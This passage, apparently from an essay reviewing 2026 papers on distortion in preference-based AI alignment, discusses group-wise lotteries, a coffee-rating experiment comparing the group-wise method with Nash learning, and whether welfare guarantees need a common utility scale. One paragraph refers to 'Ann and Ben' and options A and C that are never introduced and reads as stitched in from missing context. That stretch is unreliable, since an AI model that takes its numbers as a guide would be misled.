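This result depends on the comparisons covering different answers from those the starting model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper, studies the case where developers cut off extreme fitted rewards. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports that paper's finding that the distortion grows only in proportion to β if both answers in every comparison come from the starting model. That is the same order as Nash learning, though the exact bound differs.

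### Different lotteries for different groups

Both results are about choosing one lottery for everybody. For example, half of the users might get utility 1 from one answer and 0 from another, while the other half get the reverse. No single lottery over the two answers then has an average utility above 0.5, but a chatbot that can identify which half a user belongs to can give everyone a utility of 1.

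In an October 2026 paper, Brodkey and colleagues use information of this kind, such as what a company knows from a user's account. The developer names the groups in advance, and a user can belong to several. Training a separate model for each group is therefore hard, since a user in two groups can get only one lottery, and the number of possible combinations of groups doubles with every group added. Their algorithm keeps one lottery per group and gives each user a weighted mix of the lotteries of her groups. After each comparison, it shifts those lotteries towards the answer she chose and gives more weight to groups whose lotteries did better than the mix.

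They prove that, with enough comparisons, the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues holds for every group, with distortion measured against the best single lottery for that group. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the developer is free to give them, that group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Of the 3,744 people who rated all four, they set aside 375 to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little expertise in coffee, parents, and people who work from home. They converted the ratings into utilities from 0 to 1 and simulated one choice between two coffees for each person. The simulated person always picked the coffee they had rated higher,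 or tossed a coin if the ratings were equal. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the people, measured utility on the rest, and repeated this for 100 splits of the data. Every lottery had to stay within a fixed distance of the one that gives each coffee an equal chance.

| Method | Mean distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Group-wise method | 1.08 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for all | 1.28 |
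| Equal chance of each coffee, no training | 1.12 |

Nash learning did well for the whole population, with a distortion of 1.005, but its lottery was worse for some groups than an equal chance of each coffee. The group-wise method had the lowest distortion in all six groups. Results for the worst-served group were similar when choices were simulated with β = 4 instead of being perfectly consistent, with a distortion of 1.09 for the group-wise method and 1.27 for Nash learning.

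Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory. After looking at the data, they chose the groups by judgement, partly because the groups' tastes differed from the average. Their theory also does not cover the main experiment, because the bound is infinite when choices are perfectly consistent.

### Does the measure of loss need a common scale?

Distortion compares average utilities, and an average of several people's utilities means nothing without a common scale. Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. both get one by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β, which again assumes equal noise. In the coffee study, the scale comes from the ratings, so a one-point difference counts the same for a person who uses the whole range as for one who rates everything 3 or 4.

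The loss for Ann and Ben depends on how noisy they are relative to each other. The maximal lottery for equal numbers of Anns and Bens is A, whatever their temperatures. If they are equally noisy, A has the highest total and the loss is zero. If Ben is five times noisier, C's total is twice A's, and if he is ten times noisier, the ratio is 4. Ann's best plan is 5 units of noise above her worst, so she has a β of 5 on a scale where that gap is 1. For that β, the theorem limits the distortion to about 2.5.

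Distortion also depends on where zero is set, because it is a ratio. If we add 10 to everybody's utilities in the case where Ben is five times noisier, the averages for A and C rise from 2.5 and 5 to 12.5 and 15, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2. The distortions in the coffee study would all be closer to 1 if a coffee rated 1 had positive utility for the person drinking it.

A developer who accepts a shared β and has many choices from each person can add the fitted rewards, so she doesn't need to analyze distortion. Gölz and colleagues point out that she could recover everyone's utilities up to a constant and pick the best option without any loss. But with a single choice from each of a million anonymous users, she can't fit anybody's rewards, so a rule that counts choices is useful to her even if she is sure that everyone is equally noisy.

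Additional data might make up for the missing choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) claims that recording how long people take to choose lets a developer recover the population's average preference from anonymous data. But the method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, which also puts people on one scale.

A developer who rejects the shared β can still use the rules, because neither Nash learning nor the group-wise method takes β or anyone's utilities as an input. She also keeps part of the guarantee, since Brodkey and colleagues prove, without any assumption about utilities, that with enough data no single lottery would beat theirs by more than a small margin in any group. But without the shared β, she can't conclude that people who would not vote to replace the lottery are nearly as well off as they could be.

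She doesn't have to give up that step completely if she can put limits on how much people's noise differs. The inequality in Gölz and colleagues' proof holds for each user separately, with that user's own β. If every β lies between a lowest value β₁ and a highest value β₂, averaging over users gives a distortion of at most

(β₂/4) / (σ(β₁) − 1/2).

For values between 2 and 8, this is about 5.3, compared with 4 if everyone had a β of 8. The guarantee weakens as the range widens, and with no lower limit on β there is no guarantee. So a rule that counts choices needs no common scale, but any guarantee about the welfare it produces needs at least a rough one, such as the ranges Sen had in mind.
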